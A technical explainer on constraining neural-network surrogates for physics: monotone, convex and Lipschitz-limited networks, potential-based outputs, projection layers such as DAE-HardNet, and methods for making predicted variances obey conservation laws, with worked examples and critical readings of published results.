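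Networks can also use other operations that preserve rising functions, such as taking the maximum or minimum of two of them. The network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) returns the minimum over several branches, most of which take a maximum of rising linear functions. Taking the minimum last removes the convexity limit. For example, min(1, max(0, x)) bends upward at 0 and downward at 1. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies the idea to networks that learn a separate curve for each connection, keeping every curve rising. Their accuracy on standard tests is close to that of the best monotone networks.

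According to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022), a network with non-negative weights can need many more units than an unrestricted one to approximate the same increasing function. Wiedemann and colleagues add that built-in constraints can make training harder and favour smooth curves over detailed ones.

### Outputs that always curve upwards

The convexity that limits monotone ReLU networks is useful when the true function is convex, like the stored energy of a simple spring. A convex surrogate is also easy to minimise, because every local minimum is a global minimum.

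Brandon Amos, Lei Xu and Zico Kolter introduced input-convex neural networks in 2017. These use non-negative weights and rising convex activations, but with one freedom that a monotone network lacks. The first layer can have weights of either sign, because a straight line is convex whether it rises or falls. For example,

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

is convex, and its first-layer weights are 1 and −1. Each later layer combines the outputs of the layer before with non-negative weights. It can also take in the original input again with weights of either sign, since adding a straight line does not change the curvature.

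Runje and Shankaranarayana's layers can also make the output convex or concave in chosen inputs. The output is convex if every unit uses the convex activation, and concave, or curving downwards, if every unit uses min(0, z). A designer can therefore build a surrogate for a quantity that rises with diminishing returns, such as a reactor's yield as temperature increases over a limited range.

Convex networks provide another way to get a curve that never falls. The slope of a convex function of one variable never decreases, so a model can use the derivative of a convex network as its output. Each prediction needs a backward pass, which makes this method slower than restricting the signs of the weights directly.

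### Limits on steepness

Limiting a network's steepness guarantees that small input changes cause only small output changes. If a surrogate's steepness never exceeds 2, an input error of 0.01 can shift its output by at most 0.02. A network's Lipschitz constant is its largest steepness at any input.

Multiplying the layers' norms gives a simple upper limit on the network's slope at any input. A layer's norm is the most that its weights can stretch the distance between two points. Common activations such as ReLU and tanh never stretch distances, so the whole network cannot stretch them by more than the product of the norms.

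In the two-layer network for |x| above, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x). Moving x by 1 moves this pair by √2, so the layer's norm is √2. The second layer adds the two numbers. If both rise by 1, the pair moves by √2 and the sum by 2, so this layer's norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the true steepness of |x| is 1.

The limit is too high because it counts both units as active at once, while ReLU always switches one of them off. The gap grows with depth. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, with a steepness of 1, but the product of their norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The limit is also too high when units cancel each other. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, but the product of its norms is 2.

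Enforcing a loose limit can rule out functions that meet the requirement. To guarantee a steepness of at most 1, the program scales down the weights until the norms multiply to 1. The network for |x| then returns |x|/2, which is only half as steep as the rule allows. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) cites a proof that no ReLU network with layers limited in this way can produce |x|.

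The GroupSort activation solves this by sorting small groups of numbers instead of setting some to zero, so it loses no steepness. To compute |x|, the first layer, which has a norm of 1, maps x to (x, −x)/√2. Sorting gives (−|x|, |x|)/√2. The last layer, also with a norm of 1, subtracts the first number from the second and divides by √2, which gives exactly |x|. Cem Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that suitably limited networks with this activation can approximate every function within the steepness limit.

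Nolte and colleagues use such a network, g, to build another kind of monotone network. They limit each slope of g to between −λ and λ and add a linear term for every input that must not lower the output:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·(sum of those inputs)

The slopes of f for those inputs then lie between 0 and 2λ. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) had already proposed the formula. The norm-preserving layers are essential here because f can be flat only where g has a slope of exactly −λ. If g were a ReLU network that lost steepness, f would still rise where the true function is flat.

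The limit also has to apply to each slope separately. If λ is 1 and the program instead limits the length of the gradient of g to 1, the two slopes of g cannot both be −1. If they are equal, they can be no lower than −0.71, so f rises at a rate of at least 0.29 in each input where it should be flat. Limiting the size of each first-layer weight and the sum of the absolute weights entering each later unit gives each slope its own limit.

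The designer still has to choose λ. If the true function is steeper than 2λ anywhere, the network cannot match it. A very large λ allows steep functions but makes it harder for g to cancel the linear term where f should be flat.

The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used such networks to decide in real time which proton collisions to keep. The particles of interest travel about a centimetre before decaying, so travelling farther should never lower a collision's score. Without that rule, a network might reject unusual collisions only because they resembled faulty measurements in the training data.

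Some problems also call for a lower limit on steepness. Such a limit ensures that different inputs give clearly different outputs, so a program can recover the input from the output, for example to infer a cause from its effect. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) builds layers of the form μx + H(x), where H has a limited steepness and never counteracts the first term, and places orthogonal matrices between them, which rotate or reflect points without changing distances. If each of three layers multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 2, the whole network multiplies them by between 0.125 and 8.

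Slope limits can also be built into the activations. In *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures*, Unser, Goujon and Ducotterd (2025) learn the shape of each activation from data while keeping its slope between a chosen minimum and maximum. A minimum of 0 gives an activation that never falls, and limits of −1 and 1 give one that never increases the distance between two inputs. They penalise changes of slope and prove that the best such activation consists of straight pieces, with fewer pieces than data points, so in principle nothing is lost by using this simple shape.

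### Outputs built from a potential

Some physical laws require certain slopes to cancel exactly. A network can satisfy these laws if it learns a potential function instead of the output, and a program computes the output from the potential's slopes.

Forces that come from an energy are the simplest case. If a network learns the energy E and automatic differentiation supplies the forces,

F₁ = −∂E/∂x₁ and F₂ = −∂E/∂x₂

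then ∂F₁/∂x₂ and ∂F₂/∂x₁ both equal −∂²E/∂x₁∂x₂, because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. For example, E = x₁²x₂ gives the forces −2x₁x₂ and −x₁², and both cross-slopes are −2x₁. This symmetry is what kept the energy of the simulated water steady when the forces came from a learned energy.

The second classic case is a fluid that cannot be compressed. If u and v are its velocities in the x and y directions, as much fluid must leave any small region as enters it:

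∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

The sum on the left is the divergence of the flow. Let a network learn a single function ψ(x, y), called the stream function, and set

u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x

We can check this by hand for a network with one hidden unit, ψ = a·tanh(px + qy + c). If t is the slope of tanh at the unit's input and t′ is the slope of t, the velocities are u = a·q·t and v = −a·p·t. Then ∂u/∂x = a·q·p·t′ and ∂v/∂y = −a·p·q·t′, which add up to zero whatever the weights are. With more units, each unit's terms cancel in the same way.

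The trial functions from the previous section also work for the stream function ψ. Fluid flows along lines of constant ψ, so multiplying the network by a function φ that is zero on a wall prevents fluid from crossing the wall. Multiplying by φ² instead, as for the clamped plate, also makes the fluid stand still at the wall.

Hendriks, Jidling and colleagues (2020), in *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks*, generalise the construction to linear differential constraints. They write the constraint as an operator C that must give zero when applied to the output, and look for a second operator G such that C applied to G gives zero. The output is G applied to a network, so it satisfies the constraint for any weights.

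If nobody knows a suitable potential, G can be found by trial. For the incompressible flow, suppose that u and v are unknown combinations of the first derivatives of ψ:

u = a·∂ψ/∂x + b·∂ψ/∂y and v = c·∂ψ/∂x + d·∂ψ/∂y

The divergence is then

a·∂²ψ/∂x² + (b + c)·∂²ψ/∂x∂y + d·∂²ψ/∂y²

It is zero for every ψ only if a and d are zero and c = −b. Setting b = 1 gives the stream function again. If the trial has no solution, the designer can add higher derivatives or a second potential. For example, a three-dimensional flow needs a potential with three components.

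Hendriks and colleagues tested this on a simulated divergence-free field with noisy measurements, repeating each experiment 200 times. With 500 measurements, the constrained network was as accurate as an ordinary one with 4,000. With 4,000 measurements, a constrained network with 21 hidden units did as well as an ordinary one with 150. The constrained network also outperformed one trained with a penalty on the divergence. The constraint rules out most possible fields, so less data is needed to identify the right one. They deliberately left out techniques against overfitting in the main tests, which probably increased the constrained network's advantage.

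Programs often rescale inputs before training, and the formula for G has to include the scaling factors. Otherwise, if x and y are rescaled by different factors, a flow that is divergence-free in the new units is not divergence-free in the real ones. If G contains second derivatives, ReLU is again unsuitable. A single-valued stream function may also not exist if the region has holes. For example, water that spreads out evenly from a well satisfies the law everywhere outside the well, but no such function describes it, because the flow across any circle around the well is not zero.

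### Projecting values and slopes together

Many differential equations, especially nonlinear ones, have no convenient potential. Golder and colleagues try to enforce such equations with a projection layer in their network, DAE-HardNet. DAE stands for differential-algebraic equations, which combine equations about slopes with equations about values.

Because such a layer corrects each output separately, Golder and colleagues treat the slope d as an extra unknown. The layer looks for the value y closest to the raw output such that y and d together satisfy the differential equation and any other constraints. To connect the two, it adds a Taylor step, the usual approximation of a curve by its tangent over a short distance Δ:

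y(t) = y(t + Δ) − Δ·d

The value at t + Δ comes from the raw network. If the equation contains second derivatives, the step includes them too. The layer solves the resulting system by Newton's method, as in KKT-HardNet. During training, the loss is the error in the values plus the squared gap between d and the slope computed by automatic differentiation.

It matters whether d is the true slope of the layer's output. Take the equation dy/dt = −y, with Δ = 0.1, and suppose that the raw network is the straight line 1 − 0.5t. At t = 0, the layer needs y = 0.95 − 0.1d and d = −y, which gives

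y = 0.95/0.9 = 1.056 and d = −1.056

The pair satisfies the equation exactly. At any other time t, the same calculation gives y = (0.95 − 0.5t)/0.9, a straight line with a slope of −0.556. The layer therefore outputs a slope of −1.056 for a curve whose true slope is −0.556, and the true slope violates the equation by 0.5.

The two slopes agree if the raw network already satisfies the equation, so agreement depends on training. For example, if the network returns e^(−t), the Taylor step makes the layer's curve 0.5% too high, but the curve still has the right slope for its value. DAE-HardNet applies its hard constraint to the value and the reported slope, and uses a soft penalty to tie the reported slope to the real one. Golder and colleagues acknowledge that the reported slopes differ from the network's exact derivatives, and they rely on the penalty to shrink the gap. Constraints on values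 alone, such as a mass balance, hold for the output itself to within the solver's tolerance.

The table gives results on unseen points for two of their examples. One is the Lotka–Volterra model of a predator and its prey, with 10 of each at the start. The other is a heated rod whose ends stay cold.

| Network | Predator–prey: mean squared error | Predator–prey: average violation | Heat: mean squared error | Heat: average violation |
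|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0167 | 0.13 | 0.00014 | 0.018 |
| PINN | 0.0110 | 0.058 | 0.0021 | 0.00023 |
| DAE-HardNet | 0.0092 | 0.0000002 | 0.00014 | 0.00000000005 |

DAE-HardNet's violations are not comparable with those of the plain network and the PINN, though they look smaller by factors of hundreds of thousands or more. Golder and colleagues inserted the reported slopes into the equations for DAE-HardNet but the true slopes for the other two.

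For the predator–prey model, the gap between the reported and true slopes gives a fairer measure of the violation. The reported slopes satisfy the equations almost exactly, so the true slopes violate them by about the size of the gap. The mean squared gap was 0.00068, so the average violation was at most √0.00068, or about 0.026. That is less than half the PINN's, a real but modest improvement. The values were also somewhat more accurate.

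The results on the heat problem are less clear. The typical gap between the slopes was about 0.005, and the heat equation involves two slopes, so the violation with the true slopes could be as high as about 0.01. The PINN's violation was 0.00023, but its predictions were 15 times less accurate. With these settings, the exact temperature falls below 1% of its starting level within half a unit of time, and the data cover ten units. A network that returned zero everywhere would satisfy the heat equation perfectly and have a mean squared error of a few thousandths, not much worse than the PINN's. On this problem, DAE-HardNet was about as accurate as the plain network.

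The gap can also grow without showing up in the reported violation. Golder and colleagues tested a pair of second-order equations with different amounts of training data. The mean squared gap on unseen points was 0.0003 with 500 training points and 6.1 with 100. With 100 points, the reported slopes were typically off by about 2.5, yet the reported violation stayed below 0.000001. Golder and colleagues suggest that either the network or the projection works poorly with so little data.

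The layer takes most of the computing time. In the predator–prey example, it changed the raw outputs by only about 0.000001 by the end of training, so Golder and colleagues suggest leaving it out when making predictions. Without the layer, predictions take about as long as a plain network's, but they come from a network trained with a penalty on its slopes, and none of its constraints are guaranteed to hold.

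## How can a predicted variance be constrained?

If a surrogate's predicted values satisfy a law but its error bars are inconsistent with it, as independent error bars are in the pipe example, the constraint must also change the variances and covariances.

### How a network predicts a variance

The simplest way is to give the network two outputs for each quantity, a mean μ and a raw number s, and to use σ² = e^s as the variance, which is always positive. Training then minimises

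½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, or bell curve. If the network's error at some input is 2, this loss is smallest at σ² = 4, so the network learns to predict its own typical squared error.

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. According to NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's PhysicsNeMo toolkit for surrogates, this spread reflects uncertainty that more data near the input could reduce, while the predicted σ² usually reflects noise in the data. Many simulations have no noise. For example, one car shape gives exactly one pressure field. In these cases, σ² instead measures the error that remains because the network cannot represent the field. The total variance is the sum of σ² and the variance between the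 networks' predictions.

With several outputs, the variances and covariances form a matrix Σ, which must not give any combination of the outputs a negative variance. For example, variances of 4 and 1 with a covariance of 3 are impossible, because the difference of the two outputs would have a variance of 4 + 1 − 2 × 3 = −1. A network can satisfy this constraint by predicting a triangular matrix L and using Σ = LLᵀ. However, L has about 50 million entries for a field on 10,000 grid points, so designers often predict only the variances and set every covariance to zero. The resulting diagonal matrix cannot express a conservation law, which requires errors in different outputs to cancel.

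### Zero spread where the answer is known

The factors that fix a value at a boundary can also fix the variance there. The designer uses

σ(x) = φ(x)·s(x)

where φ is zero at the boundary and s is a positive network output. For a beam whose displacement must vanish as its length L approaches zero, φ = L would work, but it would also make the error bar grow in proportion to the length unless s learned to compensate. A factor such as 1 − e^(−L), which levels off at 1, leaves s free for long beams.

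An ensemble's variance needs no separate factor to make it zero at the boundary. If each network N is used in the trial function g + φN, the variance of the predictions is φ² times the variance of N, so it is zero where φ is zero. Similarly, if every network satisfies the same linear law, so does their average, and the quantity that the law fixes has zero variance. For example, if three networks with the pipe balance built in predict flows of (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4), their average is (5, 5), each flow has a variance of 2/3, and the covariance is −2/3. The variance of the total is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 0.

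### Two flows with a known total

A single network that predicts both means and variances has to correct them with a formula. Suppose it predicts flows of 3 and 5, with variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, and the flows must total 10.

The nearest point that satisfies the law is (4, 6). If the program corrects only the means, the variances are still 4 and 1, so the total has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. Its standard deviation is 2.2, so samples will often total 8 or 12.

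A better correction uses the fact that the law provides a second estimate of each flow. The network's direct estimate of the first flow is 3, with a variance of 4. Subtracting the second flow from the total gives 10 − 5 = 5, with a variance of 1. The most precise average of two independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its variance, so here the weights are 1/5 and 4/5:

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6

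with a variance of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. The second flow must then be 5.4, also with a variance of 0.8, and the covariance is −0.8. The total has a variance of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, so every sample obeys the law.

Orthogonal projection, which moves each output to the nearest permitted point, gives the two estimates equal weights. The resulting means are 4 and 6, the variances are both 1.25, and the covariance is −1.25. Every sample again obeys the law, but the second flow's variance rises from 1 to 1.25 because equal weighting mixes its good estimate with a poor one.

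Weighting by variance is only better if the variances are right. If the network has swapped them, so that the true variances are 1 and 4, the weighted estimate of the first flow has a true variance of 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6 instead of the predicted 0.8. The equally weighted estimate still has a variance of 1.25, as predicted. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a paper about forecasts that must add up, points out more generally that errors in an estimated covariance matrix carry over into the weights and make the corrected forecasts more uncertain.

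### The general formula

Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023) applied this correction to surrogates for differential equations in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*. Their method, ProbConserv, takes any trained model that returns a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and treats the law Ay = b as a measurement of Ay with small error variance τ.

For Gaussian quantities, a measurement shifts each output by its covariance with the measured quantity, divided by the variance of the measurement, times the surprise. The covariance of the outputs with Ay is ΣAᵀ, the variance of the measurement is AΣAᵀ + τI, and the surprise is b − Aμ. This gives

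μ′ = μ + ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ + τI)⁻¹(b − Aμ)

Σ′ = Σ − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ + τI)⁻¹AΣ

In the example, ΣAᵀ is (4, 1), AΣAᵀ is 5 and the surprise is 2. With τ = 0, the shift is (4, 1) × 2/5 = (1.6, 0.4), as before. With τ = 5, the shift is half as large, and the predicted total is 9 with a variance of 2.5. Increasing the tolerance τ from 0 therefore weakens the correction continuously, from a hard constraint towards no constraint.

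Hansen and colleagues prove that if the true solution satisfies the law exactly, reducing the tolerance brings the prediction closer to the truth, and the likelihood eventually exceeds the uncorrected model's. Their measure of distance gives more weight to errors in confident outputs, so the ordinary squared error can still rise. For example, if the true flows are 3 and 7 and the model predicts 3 and 5 with variances 4 and 1, correcting the prediction to (4.6, 5.4) raises the squared error from 4 to 5.12. When each squared error is divided by its variance, the total falls from 4 to 3.2.

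This happened in their experiments, which predicted the density of a substance spreading through a material, with the total mass known at each time. In the porous-medium equation, a larger exponent m makes the edge of the spreading substance sharper. In the Stefan problem, a model of melting, the density jumps at a moving front. The table compares the uncorrected model, orthogonal correction of the mean only, and ProbConserv with τ = 0. Mean squared errors are in ten-thousandths, and higher log-likelihoods are better.

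| Problem | Error, uncorrected | Error, mean only | Error, ProbConserv | Log-likelihood, uncorrected | Log-likelihood, mean only | Log-likelihood, ProbConserv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 1.71 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Porous medium, m = 1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 3.49 | 3.16 | 3.56 |
| Porous medium, m = 3 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 2.10 | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Porous medium, m = 6 | 7.67 | 7.61 | 10.4 | 3.81 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
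| Stefan | 53.8 | 51.8 | 18.9 | 3.53 | 2.33 | 3.56 |

At m = 6, ProbConserv raised the squared error by about a third. It reduced the errors behind the front but increased them just ahead of it, where the model was least certain and the correction was therefore largest. On the Stefan problem, making the largest corrections where the model was least certain cut the error to about a third. The predicted position of the front was centred on the true one, while the other methods placed it too far back. Adding the differential equation as a penalty gave a larger error and a larger violation of mass conservation on the Stefan problem than using no constraint.

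The likelihood gains from ProbConserv are small, at most 0.07. Correcting only the mean had a clearer effect, lowering the likelihood on four of the five problems. This correction shifts every point by the same amount, including points where the model is almost certain that the density is zero.

### A score for predicted distributions

The squared error ignores the variance. The log-likelihood uses it, but a single overconfident prediction can dominate the result. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to such cases. For a predicted random quantity Y and a true value y, it is

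CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where E is the average and Y′ is a second, independent draw from the same prediction. The first term is the typical distance from the truth. The second rewards spread, which prevents the score from always favouring narrow predictions. Lower is better, and if the prediction is a single number, the score is simply the absolute error.

For a Gaussian there is a formula that needs no sampling:

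CRPS = σ·[z(2P(z) − 1) + 2p(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here p is the standard normal density at z and P is the probability below z. If the mean is off by 1, the score is 0.94 for a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.60 for 1 and 1.25 for 5. It is lowest at a standard deviation of about 1.2, so it penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. The log-likelihood loss would be 47.7 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.5 for 1.

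Surrogate studies usually sum the CRPS of each output, which ignores covariances. In the two-flow example, variances of 0.8 get the same score whether the covariance is −0.8, as the law requires, or zero.

### Training with the correction in place

ProbConserv corrects a network after training. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbHardE2E, which makes the correction a layer of the network and trains through it, with the CRPS as the loss.

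The layer moves an output to the nearest permitted point, where a positive matrix Q defines the distance. For linear laws, this is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The matrix is

P = I − Q⁻¹Aᵀ(AQ⁻¹Aᵀ)⁻¹A

Multiplying random outputs by P turns their covariance Σ into PΣPᵀ. Since AP = A − A = 0, the quantities that the law fixes have zero variance for any Q. Setting Q to the identity matrix gives orthogonal projection, and setting it to Σ⁻¹ gives the ProbConserv formula with τ = 0. In the two-flow example, the second choice gives P the rows (0.2, −0.8) and (−0.2, 0.8), whose entries are, up to sign, the weights from the averaging argument.

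Utkarsh and colleagues used a network that predicts a mean and a variance at each grid point. The Gaussian CRPS has a closed-form formula, so training needs no samples. Drawing 100 samples per step instead made training 3.3 to 4.6 times slower. The constraint layer roughly doubles the training time of an unconstrained network.

The table gives results for networks all trained with the CRPS. Scores are in thousandths and mean squared errors in hundred-thousandths. Advection is another name for convection.

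| Problem | CRPS, no constraint | CRPS, weighted by covariance | CRPS, orthogonal | Error, no constraint | Error, weighted by covariance | Error, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Porous medium | 2.02 | 2.01 | 1.80 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Advection | 3.98 | 4.19 | 2.94 | 149 | 131 | 88 |
| Stefan | 9.51 | 7.52 | 14.15 | 425 | 186 | 395 |

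On the Stefan problem, the network with orthogonal projection scored much worse than the one with no constraint. A simplified example shows why. Of 100 grid points, the 10 near the front have a standard deviation of 0.3, the other 90 have 0.01, and the total is 1 too low. Weighting the correction by covariance raises each point near the front by about 0.1 and leaves the others almost unchanged. Orthogonal projection raises every point by 0.01, which is a full standard deviation for the 90 points away from the front and too little for the 10 near it. It also increases the standard deviation of those 90 points to about 0.014.

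Orthogonal projection scored better on the other three problems. Utkarsh and colleagues conclude that covariance weighting suits problems with very uneven uncertainty. On advection, covariance weighting scored worse than using no constraint.

The unconstrained network had the lowest squared error on both the porous-medium equation and the heat equation, though the differences on the heat equation are tiny. Orthogonally projecting a finished network's mean cannot increase the squared error when the true solution satisfies the law, so the constrained networks' higher error must come from training, which produced a different network. The choice of loss also matters. A covariance-weighted network trained on the log-likelihood had the lowest error on the porous-medium equation (6.2) but a worse CRPS (2.65).

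Training through the layer also adds less on the Stefan problem than it appears to in the table. Applying ProbConserv to a finished network gave a CRPS of 7.85, and training with the layer gave 7.52, so most of the improvement from 9.51 came from the correction itself. The squared error improved more, from 303 to 186.

Utkarsh and colleagues also tested forecasts that must add up, such as regional figures and their national total. On the road traffic data, one of five data sets, the unconstrained network had a CRPS of 40.0, compared with 55.0 and 60.6 for the two constrained versions.

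### Curved laws

The covariance formula is exact only if the correction is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. For a curved law, Utkarsh and colleagues replace P with the Jacobian J of the projection at the predicted mean, which gives the covariance JΣJᵀ. This first-order approximation treats the curve as its tangent.

Suppose two outputs must lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 1, and their raw prediction has a mean of (1, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.2 for each output. The mean is already on the circle. Near it, the projection removes changes in y₁ and keeps changes in y₂, so the formula sets the variance of y₁ to zero and leaves the variance of y₂ unchanged. The approximate distribution therefore lies on the vertical line y₁ = 1, which touches the circle only at the mean. A typical sample, (1, 0.2), violates the constraint by 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the violation would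 be 0.0004, a hundred times smaller.

ProbHardE2E uses this approximation only in training. To make a prediction, it draws samples from the raw distribution and projects each one onto the curve with an iterative solver. The projected samples satisfy the law to within the solver's tolerance, but their average does not. In the circle example, they lie on an arc, and their average is about (0.98, 0), slightly inside the circle. Someone who needs a single prediction that satisfies the law has to use the projected mean instead.

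The gains were larger for nonlinear laws than for linear ones, but again uneven. Utkarsh and colleagues imposed a nonlinear conservation law on the porous-medium equation for three ranges of the exponent m. The errors are in millionths and the scores in ten-thousandths.

| Range of m | Error, no constraint | Error, weighted by covariance | Error, orthogonal | CRPS, no constraint | CRPS, weighted by covariance | CRPS, orthogonal |
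|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 80 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 162 | 296 | 3.2 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 to 5 | 199 | 425 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 5.6 |

Both constrained networks had better scores than the unconstrained one throughout, but for m above 3 the covariance-weighted network had about twice the unconstrained network's squared error. Orthogonal projection did far better there, although the sharper fronts at large m should have favoured covariance weighting, as on the Stefan problem. A modeller therefore has to try both. Imposing the same law only after training improved the scores much less, to between 19.0 and 23.3.

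### Quantities that cannot be negative

A Gaussian has positive density at every value. If a concentration has a predicted mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model gives a 16% probability to negative concentrations. Whatever the mean, this probability can be zero only if the variance is zero.

One remedy is to predict the logarithm of the concentration, and another is to cut off the negative part of the bell curve and rescale the rest. Both give zero probability to a concentration of exactly zero, which is wrong if many true values are zero. Everink, Dong and Andersen (2022), in *Bayesian Inference with Projected Densities*, instead project each sample onto the permitted region. In the example, this sets 16% of the samples to exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged. Everink and colleagues had images in mind, where many pixels are completely dark.

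Every such method moves the mean. Projecting the samples raises it from 0.50 to 0.54, and cutting off the negative part of the distribution raises it to 0.64. The mean of projected samples always lies strictly inside the permitted region, so Everink and colleagues report the median, which can be exactly zero. The shift also affects conservation, because if every point of a field had this distribution, setting the negative samples to zero would add about 8% to the total mass. A program therefore has to project each sample onto the conservation law and the limits at the same time.

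Utkarsh and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on unnecessary oscillations, to sharpen a moving front. Its samples were less likely to be negative than those of an unconstrained network, but the method did not rule out negative values.

### Slope constraints in Gaussian processes

The most developed methods for constraining slopes use Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process assigns a joint Gaussian distribution to a function's values at all inputs. Because a slope is a limit of differences between values, the slopes are jointly Gaussian too, and the model can compute how they vary with the values.

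*Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) uses this to constrain a model's slopes to their known signs. The program selects a set of inputs, draws the slopes there from their joint distribution given that every slope has the right sign, and then draws the rest of the function to match those slopes. Repeating this gives many curves, and their spread is the new uncertainty.

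Agrell tested this on the pressure at which corroded pipelines burst. The pressure must rise with the strength of the steel and the thickness of the wall, and fall with the diameter and with the depth and length of the corroded patch. With all five inputs and 50 simulated tests, the constraints reduced the average width of the 95% interval from 11.3 to 6.5 megapascals. Across all the set-ups, the intervals narrowed by a factor of about 1.6, while the accuracy of the mean hardly changed. The constraints mostly ruled out impossible curves on either side of the mean. Agrell's measure of how well the errors match the predicted variances also changed little, but it does not distinguish intervals that are too wide from ones that are too narrow.

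In a second test, on the position of a robot arm with four inputs, the average interval width fell from 0.99 to 0.54. The mean also improved, with a score like R² rising from 0.76 to 0.88. Narrower intervals are useful in practice because engineers often design for a pessimistic estimate of a pipeline's strength, and an interval that includes impossible behaviour makes that estimate too low.

The program enforces the signs only at the selected inputs. It keeps adding inputs where a wrong sign is most likely, but in the pipeline example, with five input variables and 50 tests, Agrell still found places where the right sign had a probability of only about 0.61. Maatouk (2017), in *Finite-dimensional approximation of Gaussian processes with inequality constraints*, removes these gaps by building the function from a fixed set of simple pieces. For example, a curve made of straight lines between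 fixed points never falls if its value at each point is at least as high as at the one before. According to Agrell, a closely related method takes too long to compute with more than a few input variables.

An ensemble of networks that never decrease by construction avoids this difficulty, because every member obeys the rule at every input, and so does the average. But the edges of the error band may violate it. If one member returns 0 and the other 2x, then for positive x the mean and standard deviation are both x, so the lower edge at two standard deviations is −x, which falls. The edge is not itself a possible curve, but an engineer who used it as a cautious estimate would get a slope with the wrong sign.

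### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Each draw of the weights gives a different function, and the spread of the outputs across draws is part of the predicted variance.

*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* adds the ProbConserv formula to such a network and learns the tolerance τ for each law. The test case was a lithium-ion battery model with three inputs and eight outputs. One law relates the cell's voltage to its components, and the other requires two kinds of heat to add up to the total. The constrained network was about as accurate as an ordinary Bayesian network, and the typical violation fell by a factor of more than 100 for the voltage law and more than 10,000 for the heat law. The variances fell only slightly, from 0.0149 to 0.0140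 for the part due to noise and from 0.0074 to 0.0068 for the part due to uncertain weights.

The learned tolerance was about 0.00001 for the voltage law and about 0.14 for the heat law. The paper attributes the larger tolerance to noisier measurements. But the tolerance's distribution barely changed from the one the researchers chose before training, which suggests that the data had little influence on it. A tolerance that large should also allow sizeable violations, so the sharp fall in the heat violation is hard to explain.

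To limit the number of outputs, the method keeps only the corrected variances and drops the covariances. In the two-flow example, each flow would have a variance of 0.8, and the covariance would be treated as zero. The total would still have the right mean, but its variance would be 1.6 instead of zero, so samples would break the law by about 1.3.

A different approach puts the constraint into the distribution over the weights, so that weights whose outputs enter a forbidden region are unlikely before the network sees any data. *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to predict the joint angles of a moving person, with limits taken from recorded motion. On the test data, the constraint reduced the probability of an impossible angle from 18.4% to less than 0.001%. But the typical error rose by two thirds and the log-likelihood fell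 from 101 to −684, although the paper describes the performance of the constrained and unconstrained networks as similar. The constraint is soft, because enough contradictory data can outweigh it.

### When the constraint is wrong

The formula for the corrected covariance Σ′ does not contain b, the value that the law prescribes, so the corrected variances are the same however badly the prediction and the law disagree. Suppose the true flows are 4 and 6, but a faulty meter reports a total of 20. The raw prediction is still (3, 5) with variances of 4 and 1. Weighting by covariance now gives means of 12.6 and 7.4, again with variances of 0.8. The first flow is off by 8.6, almost ten times its reported standard deviation.

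The disagreement is easy to detect before the correction. The raw total is 8 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a reported total of 20 is more than five standard deviations away, while the correct total of 10 is less than one away. A large gap means that the law, its data or the network is wrong.

Alam, Uddin and Pasha (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Neurosymbolic Uncertainty Quantification with Bayesian Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, propose to widen the variance when the correction is large:

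new variance = σ² + λ × (length of the correction)²

With λ = 1 and orthogonal projection, a total of 10 requires a correction of (1, 1), which adds 2 to each variance. A total of 20 requires (6, 6), which adds 72 and raises the standard deviation to 8.6. The actual error in the first flow is 5, so the wider interval is justified. But adding 72 to each variance separately makes the total uncertain, and samples violate the law again. Passing the extra variance through the projection avoids this, since it adds 36 to each variance and subtracts 36 from the covariance. The user still has to choose λ.

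*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) derives a similar widening from probability theory. It treats the covariance matrix as uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of past errors. The corrected prediction then follows a t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the gap between the prediction and the law multiplies the whole covariance matrix. For one law, the factor is

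(ν + z²) / (ν + 1)

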